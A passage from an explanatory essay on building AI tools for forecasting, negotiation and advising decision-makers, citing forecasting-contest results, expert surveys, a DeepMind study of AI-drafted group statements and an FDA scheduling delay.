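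MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to build AI tools for forecasting, making deals and advising decision-makers, and to have them in wide use before the acceleration begins. Forecasting tools have improved the most. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

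Decisions about AI need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make than ordinary ones. For example, a government considering a treaty wants to know how the risk would change if it signed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts thought it was still behind the best human forecasters.

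Officials also have to use the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that getting them to do so may be harder than making the forecasts accurate. One such company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but the founder of another said hedge funds were the quickest to buy. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37% expected this, and a slightly larger share expected people to get worse.

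There is less evidence on negotiation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in which an AI read the opinions of small groups of British people on divisive political questions and drafted statements the group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The participants had no secrets to protect and nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike two governments that suspect each other of training a more powerful model.

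If these tools work, they weaken the case for relying on general progress, because they come from AI development itself. Someone who wants better decisions before 2029 would do more by adapting existing AI for treaty negotiators than by raising economic growth. Old procedures could still delay the results. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its main meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice contributed to the delay.
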